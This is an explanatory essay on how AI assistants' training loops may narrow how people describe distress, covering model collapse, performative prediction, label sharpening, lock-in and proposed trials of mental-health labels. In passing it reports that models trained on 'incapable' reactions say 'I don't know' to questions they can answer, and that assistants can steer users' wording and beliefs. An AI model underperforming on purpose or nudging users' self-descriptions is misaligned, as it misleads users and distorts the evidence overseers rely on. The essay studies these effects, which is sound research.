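Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that companies, regulators and clinicians treat long, personal exchanges with AI as a sign of confusion or dependence. In their account, users learn to hide such exchanges or give them up, and products make them harder by cutting long conversations short. Researchers then see few of them in the data, conclude that they are marginal or abnormal, and so reinforce the original judgement. Bye and Kuhlmann compare this to Hacking's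 looping effect and argue that the resulting data reflect the conditions under which people wrote as well as what they want.

One of Bye and Kuhlmann's examples is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many objected that they had lost something valuable. Bye and Kuhlmann say other people then treated these objections as further evidence of unhealthy dependence, so users could hardly deny being dependent without seeming to confirm it.

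The argument is plausible but mainly conceptual, and its central claim is hard to check. If fewer people write about attachment to a chatbot, they may fear disapproval, or fewer of them may be attached, and the silence looks the same either way. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that some companion products cause real harm, and that a warning may protect some people even if it discourages others from speaking. Their point about the data holds in either case. A developer can't learn how common a feeling is from chats alone if its own product has changed how willing people are to mention it.

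### What a model learns from first-person reactions

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that users' words can teach a model more than a few phrases when they reach a training set. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained ten open-weight models on a few hundred brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set of reactions as if by someone who held one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive opposite of one of these. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

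The idea came from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, whose theory underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In that theory, a core belief about oneself shapes a person's immediate thoughts, how they cope, what they notice and remember, and how they explain events. Wu and colleagues trained the models on immediate thoughts alone, then used a questionnaire to test for the other effects. Each question described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief, and the researchers recorded which reply the model assigned the highest probability.

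Before training, each belief accounted for a sixth of the choices on average. Afterwards, models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often at the levels they had not trained on. Training on neutral replies to the same events didn't produce this shift, and a general turn towards gloomy or cheerful answers explained only part of it. However, models trained on "unlovable" moved further towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable". Models trained on "incapable" were also about three to six times as likely as those trained on "capable" to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly.

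The comparison most relevant to users' text is between different ways of presenting the same sentences. The table gives the average shift towards the trained belief, in percentage points.

| How the sentences appeared in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| As another person's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| As entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
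| As examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Training on another person's thoughts, which Nora's messages most resemble, still had most of the effect. The models also judged other people differently, including a character who never appeared in training. An assistant that picked up a belief from users' writing might therefore apply it when interpreting the next user. Removing the word "burnout" from the data wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the models picked up beliefs that the training text rarely named.

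The experiment is much more concentrated than real training data. Each model saw reactions from a single belief, and mixing in reactions from another belief weakened the effect, whereas users' chats contain millions of outlooks. Developers also often train a model to produce only the assistant's side of a conversation, so the model learns to respond to Nora's words rather than imitate them. In pre-training on public posts, however, a model learns to predict the writer's own first-person words.

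## What repeated retraining does to the range of descriptions

Nora's chats form a tiny part of the next model's training data, and that model's users will supply data for the one after it. Over many rounds the range of descriptions could narrow, until people with different troubles hear and use the same few words for them. Most research on repeated retraining covers a simpler case, in which each model learns from text that an earlier model wrote, with no people describing themselves.

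*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the result model collapse. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of its data. Later, its output has very little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is that every training set is a finite sample, so each model learns from an incomplete copy of what came before.

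### How copying loses variety

Suppose people rate their dread of work on a long scale, and the ratings follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The simplest model of these ratings is another bell curve.

1. Draw $n$ ratings from the true curve.
2. Fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those ratings most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average $\bar{x}$, and the fitted variance is $\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2$.
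3. Throw the ratings away, draw $n$ new ones from the fitted curve, and fit again.

On average, the fitted variance is slightly too small, because the ratings lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. An identity gives the size of the error:

$$\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 = \sum (x_i - \mu)^2 - n(\bar{x} - \mu)^2$$

The expected value of the right-hand side is $n\sigma^2 - \sigma^2$. Dividing by $n$ gives

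$$E[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

Each round reduces the expected variance by the same fraction, so after $t$ rounds it is $(1 - 1/n)^t\sigma^2$. With 100 ratings per round, about 37% of the original variance is left on average after 100 rounds. Most runs end up with less, and the median is about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average.

Correcting the formula to divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. By chance, the curve gets a little wider in some rounds and narrower in others. These changes multiply, and in almost every run the narrowing eventually outweighs the widening, while a few extremely wide runs keep the average constant.

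Rare labels can disappear even faster. If 1 person in 1,000 uses a certain description, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain nobody who uses it with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A model that only reproduces the labels in its sample can't bring back a description missing from that sample. Shumailov and colleagues show that, in this simple setting, a description with an original share of $q$ eventually vanishes with probability $1-q$, which is 99.9% for a share of 0.1%.

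A web corpus draws on far more than 1,000 people, so it would contain this description many times. The description is more likely to be lost in post-training, because a few thousand chosen examples could easily include no instance of it. The loss would also affect some groups more than others. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that collapse may affect speakers of less common languages and members of marginalised communities earlier and more severely, because so little of the data comes from them. A depressed person who complains mainly of headaches and dizziness could be affected in the same way when she writes to an assistant trained mostly on English-language forums.

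Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts real text. Perplexity started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. When each round of training included a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

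The researchers generated each continuation with beam search, which was a second source of narrowing. Beam search looks for highly probable text instead of drawing words at random, so unusual wording would have become rarer even with an unlimited sample.

### Does keeping human writing prevent collapse?

Developers don't usually throw away their old data, as the bell-curve example does. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data at every round with adding each model's output to everything collected before. For a simple linear model, the error after $n$ rounds is

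$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le c\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

where $c$ is the error of the first model, which learned only from real data. After 100 rounds, replacement makes the error 100 times as large as at the start, while accumulation makes it only about 1.6 times as large. The difference arises because the $i$-th batch is only $1/i$ of the accumulated data, and squaring the error reduces its contribution to $1/i^2$.

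Experimental results matched the formula. The researchers trained small language models on children's stories, and performance worsened when they replaced the stories with model-generated text but not when they added that text to the stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so even the "real" data in this test was synthetic.

Accumulating data worked less well for pictures of faces, where it slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. The later models still produced both men and women, but no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories. Average error can therefore stay low while minor details disappear. An uncommon way of describing distress is more like one of these details than like a person's sex, so it could disappear too.

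In practice, new human writing also keeps arriving, mixed with AI text that nobody can reliably pick out. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out what happens to an accumulating bell-curve model in that situation. If a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the batch added at round $t$ is synthetic, the model converges on the truth exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

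where $n_t$ is the size of that batch and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the whole dataset once it has been added. Each term is the share of the dataset that is fresh and human, and these shares have to add up without limit. Any fixed share of human data satisfies the condition, even 1%.

Convergence can be extremely slow, though. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean improves as quickly as it would with purely human data, but above half it improves more slowly. A short calculation from Turgeman and Tirer's set-up shows that with 90% synthetic data, the total number of rounds must eventually grow about 32-fold to halve the squared error. A developer might release a new model only once or twice a year, so a guarantee of eventual convergence has little practical value.

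Other recent work is more pessimistic. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier research implied, and that small fixed proportions are not enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists some studies in which mixing real and synthetic data did serious damage, others in which it did none, and others in which it helped.

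Some of these disagreements come from definitions. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed only if its error grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts one as collapsed if it does significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error levels off at 1.6 times its starting value has collapsed by the second definition but not the first. The set-ups differ too. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome depends on how good the first model was, how much real data stays in the mix and how the size of the training set changes.

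Total collapse is therefore unlikely if a developer keeps old human text and continues to collect more. The loss of uncommon descriptions is harder to rule out, because most of these results concern average error, and rare cases contribute little to that average.

### What happened to medical records

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in a health setting. The researchers analysed more than 800,000 synthetic data points, including clinical notes, X-ray reports and chest images. In the main experiments, they trained a model on real records, used it to generate synthetic ones, and then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only the synthetic records. They repeated this for four generations.

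The records converged on generic cases. In a set of radiology reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample. In general clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 222. Among synthetic chest images, the share that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%.

Notes about eye patients were a partial exception, because their vocabulary more than tripled. But most of the added words were irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common. A developer who checked for narrowing by counting distinct words would have concluded that these notes were becoming richer.

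The models also became more confident as they got worse. In one experiment, the last generation had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own output, which is close to complete certainty, and 211.5 on real reports. Another model wrote reports on real chest X-rays, and the rate at which it reported nothing acute despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Two doctors who corrected AI-written discharge summaries had to rewrite 57% of the text when the model had learned from real summaries, and 88% for the last two generations.

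He and colleagues then tried three remedies. The table shows how well the fourth generation predicted real radiology reports under each. Lower numbers are better. The model trained on real reports started at about 5.4.

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to five times as much | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
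| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Adding more synthetic text increased the damage, while even 25% real data prevented most of it on this measure. The filter kept synthetic reports that resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports. Filtering hardly changed perplexity but raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93, compared with thousands in the original reports. So 25% real data preserved the model's ability to predict ordinary reports much better than it preserved variety. He and colleagues suggest that 50–75% real data may be necessary.

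These figures describe an extreme case. Except in the tests of remedies, every generation of models after the first trained only on AI text, whereas a hospital's records would fill with AI text gradually. Much of the work used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The paper also gives two different figures for the fall in an overall safety score, 55% and 70%. The experiments mostly concerned physical illness, where an X-ray can show that a report is wrong. There is no similar test for whether a patient's notes have drifted from "grief" to "depression".

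### When people change too

Research on model collapse treats human writing as a fixed source that synthetic text dilutes. But if users adopt an assistant's words, human writing changes too, and adding more of it to the training data may not restore the earlier range of descriptions.

The mathematics of performative prediction allows for this. Perdomo and colleagues coined the term for predictions that change the data they are later judged or retrained on. Fybish and Susnjak's review of the field, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2025), gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will default and therefore charges more interest, which may then cause the default. Predictions can also prevent what they predict, as when a hospital gives extra care to a patient it expects to be readmitted and the care keeps him well.

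Ordinary machine learning looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise the expected loss $\ell$ on a fixed distribution of data. In performative prediction, the distribution $D(\theta)$ depends on the model that the developer releases:

$$PR(\theta) = E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A model can therefore score well for two quite different reasons: it fits the world, or it has changed the world to fit.

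An invented example shows how this could work with labels. Some people have an ambiguous experience that they could call either "anxiety" or "stress". Let $p$ be the share who call it anxiety. An assistant learns from their writing, and when new users describe the experience it says "anxiety" with frequency

$$m = \frac{p^g}{p^g + (1-p)^g}$$

The exponent $g$ controls sharpening, the tendency to overuse whichever word is already more common. When $g = 1$, the assistant uses each word as often as people do. When $g = 2$, it turns a 60–40 split into 69–31.

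In the next round, a share $u$ of people adopt whatever word the assistant uses. The rest use the word they would have chosen anyway, which is "anxiety" for a share $b$ of them:

$$p_{\text{next}} = (1-u)\,b + u\,m$$

Take $b = 0.6$, $u = 0.5$ and $g = 2$, and start with $p = 0.6$.

| Round | People who say "anxiety" ($p$) | How often the assistant says it ($m$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
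| 1 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Eventually | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Nobody's experience has changed, but a developer who had only the text would see reported anxiety rise from 60% to 75%. A program that always guessed "anxiety" would also go from 60% to 75% correct without learning anything.

With $g = 1$, $p$ stays at 0.60, even though half of all people still take their word from the assistant. If a news story briefly pushed $p$ up to 0.70, $p$ would fall to 0.65 in the next round and then continue back towards 0.60. An assistant that reproduces the existing proportions therefore slows the return to normal, while the amplification comes from sharpening.

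The effect depends heavily on $u$, and a value of one half is almost certainly too high. If only one person in twenty adopted the assistant's word, $p$ would settle at about 0.605, a change too small for most surveys to detect. The assistant would still say "anxiety" 70% of the time, so its language can be considerably narrower than its users' even when it hardly influences them. Studies of uptake have measured something like $u$ only in small groups and for other kinds of judgement.

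People's independent vocabulary limits the drift, much as old human data limits model collapse. Because $b$ stays at 0.6 in the example, $p$ can never exceed 0.80, however strongly the assistant sharpens. But $b$ might not stay fixed, since a teenager may learn the word from friends who learned it from an assistant. If the people who ignored the assistant used both words in the proportions of the previous round, the limit would disappear and $p$ would climb towards 1.

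Stronger influence can also make the outcome depend on small chance differences at the start. Suppose people would otherwise be evenly split, so $b = 0.5$, and $u$ is raised to 0.8. An exact 50–50 split is then unstable. If "anxiety" begins slightly ahead, it ends up at about 89%, and if it begins slightly behind, it falls to about 11%.

### Do assistants sharpen?

Accuracy alone gives developers a reason to build assistants that sharpen, meaning they use the more common description even more often than users do. Like the neural network in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, an assistant that has to choose between two words will be right most often if it always picks the more common one.

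Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found extreme sharpening when they asked GPT-4o to choose between two answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%. In 200 separate requests, it gave the more likely answer every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly said 70% and 30%.

The same problem appeared in simulated surveys, where GPT-4o answered opinion questions while playing people with given characteristics. In 57% of the combinations of person and question that were repeated 50 times, all 50 answers were identical. Real people with the same age, income and politics often disagree, so a set of such answers would be much more uniform than those of the group it represents.

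Post-training seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between requested and actual distributions in the open OLMo-2 models, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible gap). The gap grew from 0.24 after pre-training to 0.32 after training on example replies, 0.41 after training on preferences, and 0.44 after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. In Qwen2.5, a separate family of models, the gap was 0.20 before extra pre-training and 0.17 after it, but post-training widened it to 0.54.

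Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which training on example replies preserved variety and preference training reduced it, while *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a study that found a major loss during training on example replies. The OLMo-2 results suggest that both stages can contribute. Preference training is known to reduce variety partly because raters tend to favour familiar text. A small set of examples can also noticeably affect what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

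*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models on some datasets do the opposite of sharpening and produce more variety than people do. In the worked example, that corresponds to a $g$ below 1. With $g = 0.5$, the share of people who say "anxiety" would drift down from 60% to about 57%, because the assistant would offer the less common word more often than people use it.

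None of these tests measured how often an assistant uses each word for an ambiguous complaint. Picking an answer with a stated probability is an artificial task, and a reply to Nora doesn't have to pick one word for her trouble. So the value of $g$ for "burnout" or "anxiety" is unknown.

### Early advantage and lock-in

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to the worked example. In its model, users choose their favourites among an AI system's outputs, the next system trains on those favourites, and users' preferences drift towards whatever the system produces. If the system trains on nothing else, one type of output can take over completely, and which one does depends on an early advantage. If each round also includes enough data from a fixed outside source, the system always settles into the same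 state, wherever it started.

The researchers tested this with a model that draws ten kinds of picture, such as aeroplanes and cats. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate when the users initially preferred cats. With 90% outside data, all ten kinds stayed close to equal under either initial preference.

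The experiment simulated users with a formula that moved their preferences by only 1% of the remaining distance in each round, so after 20 rounds they had kept more than four-fifths of their original preference. The takeover therefore came mostly from repeated selection by users who had hardly changed, which makes it better evidence about the ratings route than about people who adopt a new word. At the experiment's settings, the proof that outside data prevents a takeover guarantees stability only if fewer than one training example in a billion is synthetic, but the system stayed stable with one in ten.

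Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask whether such a loop could fix a whole population's beliefs. They imagine $N-1$ people and one AI system that all try to estimate the same quantity. The system gives weight $\lambda_1$ to each person's belief, and each person gives weight $\lambda_2$ to the system's. People treat the system's opinion as independent evidence, although it already contains their own, so they count their own evidence twice. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

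$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, the group crosses this threshold once both weights exceed 0.1. The weights would shrink as the number of users grew, since no developer lets one person's opinion count for a tenth as much as the system's own, so the low threshold is less alarming than it looks for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The model also assumes a true answer exists. When people could reasonably say either "anxiety" or "stress", a population could settle on one word without anyone being wrong and still lose a useful distinction.

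Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, which held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy summarised all their opinions and presented the summary as an authority. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. The result is weak evidence about people for the same reason as the simulated conversation about paranoia, and also because the instructions told each copy how far to trust the authority.

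The third source of evidence was about 838,000 real ChatGPT conversations from a one-year period, taken from a public collection called WildChat. The team measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If new models absorb users' ideas and repeat them, variety should begin to fall faster when a new version arrives.

On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could study. The rest of the evidence was mixed. Over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two results were statistically significant.

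A new version might also change what people ask because it is better at certain tasks, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and they call the evidence early-stage. The analysis also doesn't establish whether people's beliefs changed, because a message to ChatGPT often reflects a task more than an opinion.

### Is people's writing becoming more alike?

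Experiments on writing give clearer evidence that assistants reduce variety, at least while people are using them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites two. Doshi and Hauser found that help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, produced less varied content. Neither result shows how people write when they stop using the assistant. Nora's posts could sound like everyone else's when ChatGPT drafts them, while her messages to friends stay the same.

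Retraining on such assisted work could narrow the range of descriptions further. *LLM Biases* (2026) models a recommendation system whose users let an AI agent make some of their choices, and proves that retraining on the resulting records makes the choices more concentrated. Asking an assistant to write a post about a bad month is similar, because the assistant then chooses some of the words.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence from outside the laboratory and reports that writing style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. On Reddit, language model use is also associated with the loss of linguistic signs that used to reveal a writer's personality, background or psychological state.

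The Reddit result is the most relevant to distress, but its cause is uncertain. The estimate described earlier put AI-written posts at only a few percent of Reddit posts in late 2024, which seems too few to change the style of the whole site. Detectors may miss posts that people wrote and then had an assistant polish, or people may have picked up the style from reading AI text. The mix of people who post on Reddit may also have changed.

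If the signs of psychological state are fading, later models would have less evidence for interpreting a user. An assistant that tidied up Nora's post might remove the short, flat sentences that hinted at how tired she was but keep the word "burnout". A model trained on many such posts would learn more from the label and less from the surrounding text.

But similar style does not imply similar labels. Two people can ask an assistant to polish their posts and get back posts in the same style, one about grief and the other about burnout. Sourati and colleagues also discuss evidence that model output leans towards mainstream perspectives as well as mainstream style, which makes convergence on labels more plausible. To detect that convergence directly, researchers would need to count how often people use each word for the same kind of trouble and track those counts over several generations of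 models.

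## How to test whether the loop is real

Suppose a developer checks its assistant's guesses about users' anxiety against what those users say about themselves a month later. As with Nora's report of burnout, agreement could mean that the guesses were right, that the assistant changed how anxious users were, or that it changed only how they described themselves. A developer that counted all three as accuracy would think the assistant was improving as users picked up its vocabulary.

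### When agreement stops being evidence

This is the problem that *Mental AI* calls criterion endogeneity. The criterion is whatever evaluators check a guess against, such as a questionnaire. In shortened form, the preprint's equations separate what evaluators want to know from what they can observe:

$$T = q^*(m) \qquad\qquad C = q(r, x, e)$$

The target $T$ depends only on the person's mental state $m$. The criterion $C$ comes from the person's report $r$, their behaviour and other outward signs $x$, and their circumstances $e$, including how others treat them. Once people use the assistant, its replies can affect $r$, $x$ and $e$. $C$ can then move towards the assistant's guess while $T$ stays the same.

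In an invented example, an assistant tells 50 people that their trouble sounds like anxiety. Thirty would have agreed beforehand, and ten more agree after the conversation, so agreement rises from 60% to 80%. An interviewer who doesn't know what the assistant said assesses all 50 before and after, and finds 30 cases of anxiety both times. If the interviewer is right, the assistant's guess was correct for 60% of people, and the 20-point rise came from people changing how they described themselves.

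The same 80% would mean something else if the interviewer's results were different.

| Cases before | Cases after | Likely explanation | Accuracy of the original guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | Ten people changed their description but not their state | 60% |
| 30 | 40 | Ten people became anxious | 60% |
| 40 | 40 | Ten people recognised anxiety they already had | 80% |

Without the first interview, researchers could not tell the second row from the third, although the assistant may have done harm in one and good in the other. They would also have to follow individuals, because if ten people recovered while ten others became anxious, the total would not change.

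A helpful assistant can look inaccurate when it prevents an outcome it predicted, just as a hospital can when it prevents a readmission it predicted. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, a plain-language essay on the same framework, gives the example of a system that correctly predicts that someone will withdraw from other people, then helps him become more sociable.

*Mental AI* also distinguishes external from reflexive criteria. An external criterion, such as body temperature or loan repayment, means the same thing whether or not the person accepts the system's classification. A reflexive criterion, such as self-reported anxiety, depends partly on how people interpret themselves. Many measures fall in between, including a clinician's rating based on what a patient says. *Mental AI* predicts that criterion endogeneity will be worst where external criteria are scarce.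 Burnout fits that description, since no blood test could settle whether Nora has it.

### A trial of labels

The most direct experiment would recruit people with ambiguous complaints, exclude anyone in crisis, and randomly assign each person to one of four versions of an assistant:

- **Label withheld:** it helps with the complaint in the person's own words.
- **Label shown:** it says that the complaint sounds like anxiety.
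- **Several possibilities:** it mentions anxiety alongside stress, poor sleep and a thyroid problem.
- **Different label:** it says that the complaint sounds like stress.

The first of the preprint's ten propositions is that people who receive a single label will move towards it more than people in the first or third group. The seventh is that when an assistant treats people according to its guess about them, the guess will agree better with their later reports than with independent assessments. Other propositions are that effects will be larger when people are unsure what they feel, when an institution acts on the guess, and when the assistant remembers earlier conversations. Another is that people who repeatedly meet the same few categories will come to describe themselves in less varied language.

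The fourth group matters because a label may catch on simply by being the obvious word. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) dealt with the same difficulty in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Existing preferences can't explain the gap, because the word each player saw was assigned at random.

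Only 15 players noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. But calling a cup a mug has no consequences, and Nora would probably think longer before calling herself ill. The test also came within minutes, so it can't show whether the words lasted.

People in a trial may repeat a label because they think the researchers want them to. The ADHD workshop trial by Sandra and colleagues guarded against this well. Participants thought they were judging the quality of health workshops, and the assistants collecting the data didn't know which workshop anyone had attended. Twelve of the 215 participants became suspicious, but leaving them out didn't change the main result. A trial of labels could use a similar cover story, then ask people privately, weeks later, how they had been, before showing them any checklist containing the word "anxiety".

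Interviewers should not know the label either. *Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms* reports three experiments in which people read about someone with mild depressive symptoms. They were more likely to misremember the symptoms as severe if the person was described as genetically predisposed to depression. Clinicians with master's degrees made the same mistake. Hiding the label from interviewers doesn't make participants forget it, though, so interviewers should ask for particulars, such as how many nights this week a participant slept for less than six hours.

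Even people's memories of specific experiences can change. Lebowitz and Ahn (2017), in *Testing Positive for a Genetic Predisposition to Depression Magnifies Retrospective Memory*, led randomly chosen people to believe that they had a genetic predisposition to depression. These people reported more depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks than the others did. The two weeks were already over when they heard the result, so only their memory or their report could have changed. Daily diaries that begin before a user's first conversation with the AI would avoid much of this problem.

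Researchers could also collect sleep records from a wristband, days absent from work, or doctor visits. These measures don't depend on anyone's choice of words, but a label can still affect them. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* describes a study of people with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Those who knew they had the variant did worse on one memory test than those who didn't. This was a single study, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a poor score in a trial of labels might reflect what someone believes about herself as well as her condition.

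No single measure can show whether people's state has changed or only their description of it. If only their wording changes, the label has probably affected just the description. If the diaries, absences and blinded interviews change too, people's state has probably changed as well.

The trial should also record benefits. *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* (Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom, 2025), a review of how people respond to learning about their genetic risk, reports that some patients felt less shame once they had a biological explanation for their depression, while others became more pessimistic about treatment. An assistant's label might also have mixed effects, and a trial that counted only how many people adopted the label would miss them.

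*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) suggests that a trial like this is practical. Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. They edited the model's activations to vary how relationship-seeking its replies were, from much less than usual to much more. Researchers studying labels could use the same method to vary how firmly an assistant names a condition. If users' uptake of the label rose steadily with firmness, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

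The effect may be small, so the trial may need to be large. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80% agreement, but nearly 1,500 in each to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 65%. A small trial that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence against a loop whose effects might build up slowly.

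If a large trial found that all four groups described themselves similarly after a month, that would be a serious problem for the hypothesis. The loop would have failed at uptake, at least for that label and those people. *Mental AI* proposes a similar test of its own theory. Its central claim would fail if independent criteria and criteria exposed to the system's influence repeatedly led to the same conclusions, but this has not yet been tested. The evidence on longer conversations is also thin, and Dohnány and colleagues present their simulated conversations as groundwork for controlled tests with people.

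### What would have happened otherwise

A trial measures an effect relative to something else. In simplified notation, *Mental AI* defines the effect on an outcome $Y$ as

$$\Delta(Y) = Y_{\text{guess used}} - Y_{\text{comparison}}$$

and warns that no single comparison suits every question. Comparing a label with no label measures the effect of the assistant's wording. Comparing it with a doctor's opinion measures something else.

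Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* shows how much the choice of comparison can affect a chatbot's apparent benefit. A four-week trial found that a therapy chatbot called Therabot improved symptoms compared with a waiting list, but being on a waiting list may itself make people feel worse. In an experiment on loneliness, fifteen minutes with GPT-3 helped about as much as fifteen minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone did not help.

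Without an assistant, Nora might have typed "tired all the time, dread work" into a search engine and read about burnout. In that case the assistant made little difference to her, even if a trial found that its label strongly influenced people who would otherwise have received no label. Tappin suggests using time-use diaries, and experiments in which people give up chatbots for a while, to find out what chatbots replace. He also warns that the alternatives change as more people adopt chatbots.

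This makes an unexposed comparison group hard to find. The friend Nora might have asked could have learned "burnout" from an assistant. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a word favoured by one highly connected speaker reached people who had never been in contact with that speaker. People who don't use assistants may likewise pick up assistants' labels from people who do. Comparing users with non-users would then underestimate the total effect.

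### Tests on whole populations

Individual trials are too short to capture changes that take years, so researchers would also need to compare people who gain access to a product at different times. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) did this with Facebook, which reached American colleges at different times, and found that its arrival at a college worsened students' mental health.

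Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an assistant gains a memory feature in the United States but not yet in Britain. Over the same months, the share of users who call themselves anxious rises from 20% to 26% in the United States and from 18% to 22% in Britain. The estimated effect is

$$(26 - 20) - (22 - 18) = 2 \text{ percentage points}$$

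This is right only if the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *A Causal Link Between Facebook and Mental Health*, Makarin describes the equivalent assumption for colleges, that their students' mental health followed parallel trends before Facebook arrived.

ChatGPT's memory offers an opportunity to test for the loop because its rollout differed between countries. In April 2025 OpenAI began to let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats, but Business Standard reported that the feature was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and some neighbouring countries. LatestLY's *OpenAI's Rollout of ChatGPT Memory Improvements to Plus and Pro Users* reports that paying users there received it later. When OpenAI extended a lighter version to free users, people in those countries saw a prompt before activating it,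 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025). Elsewhere it came on automatically for anyone already using memory.

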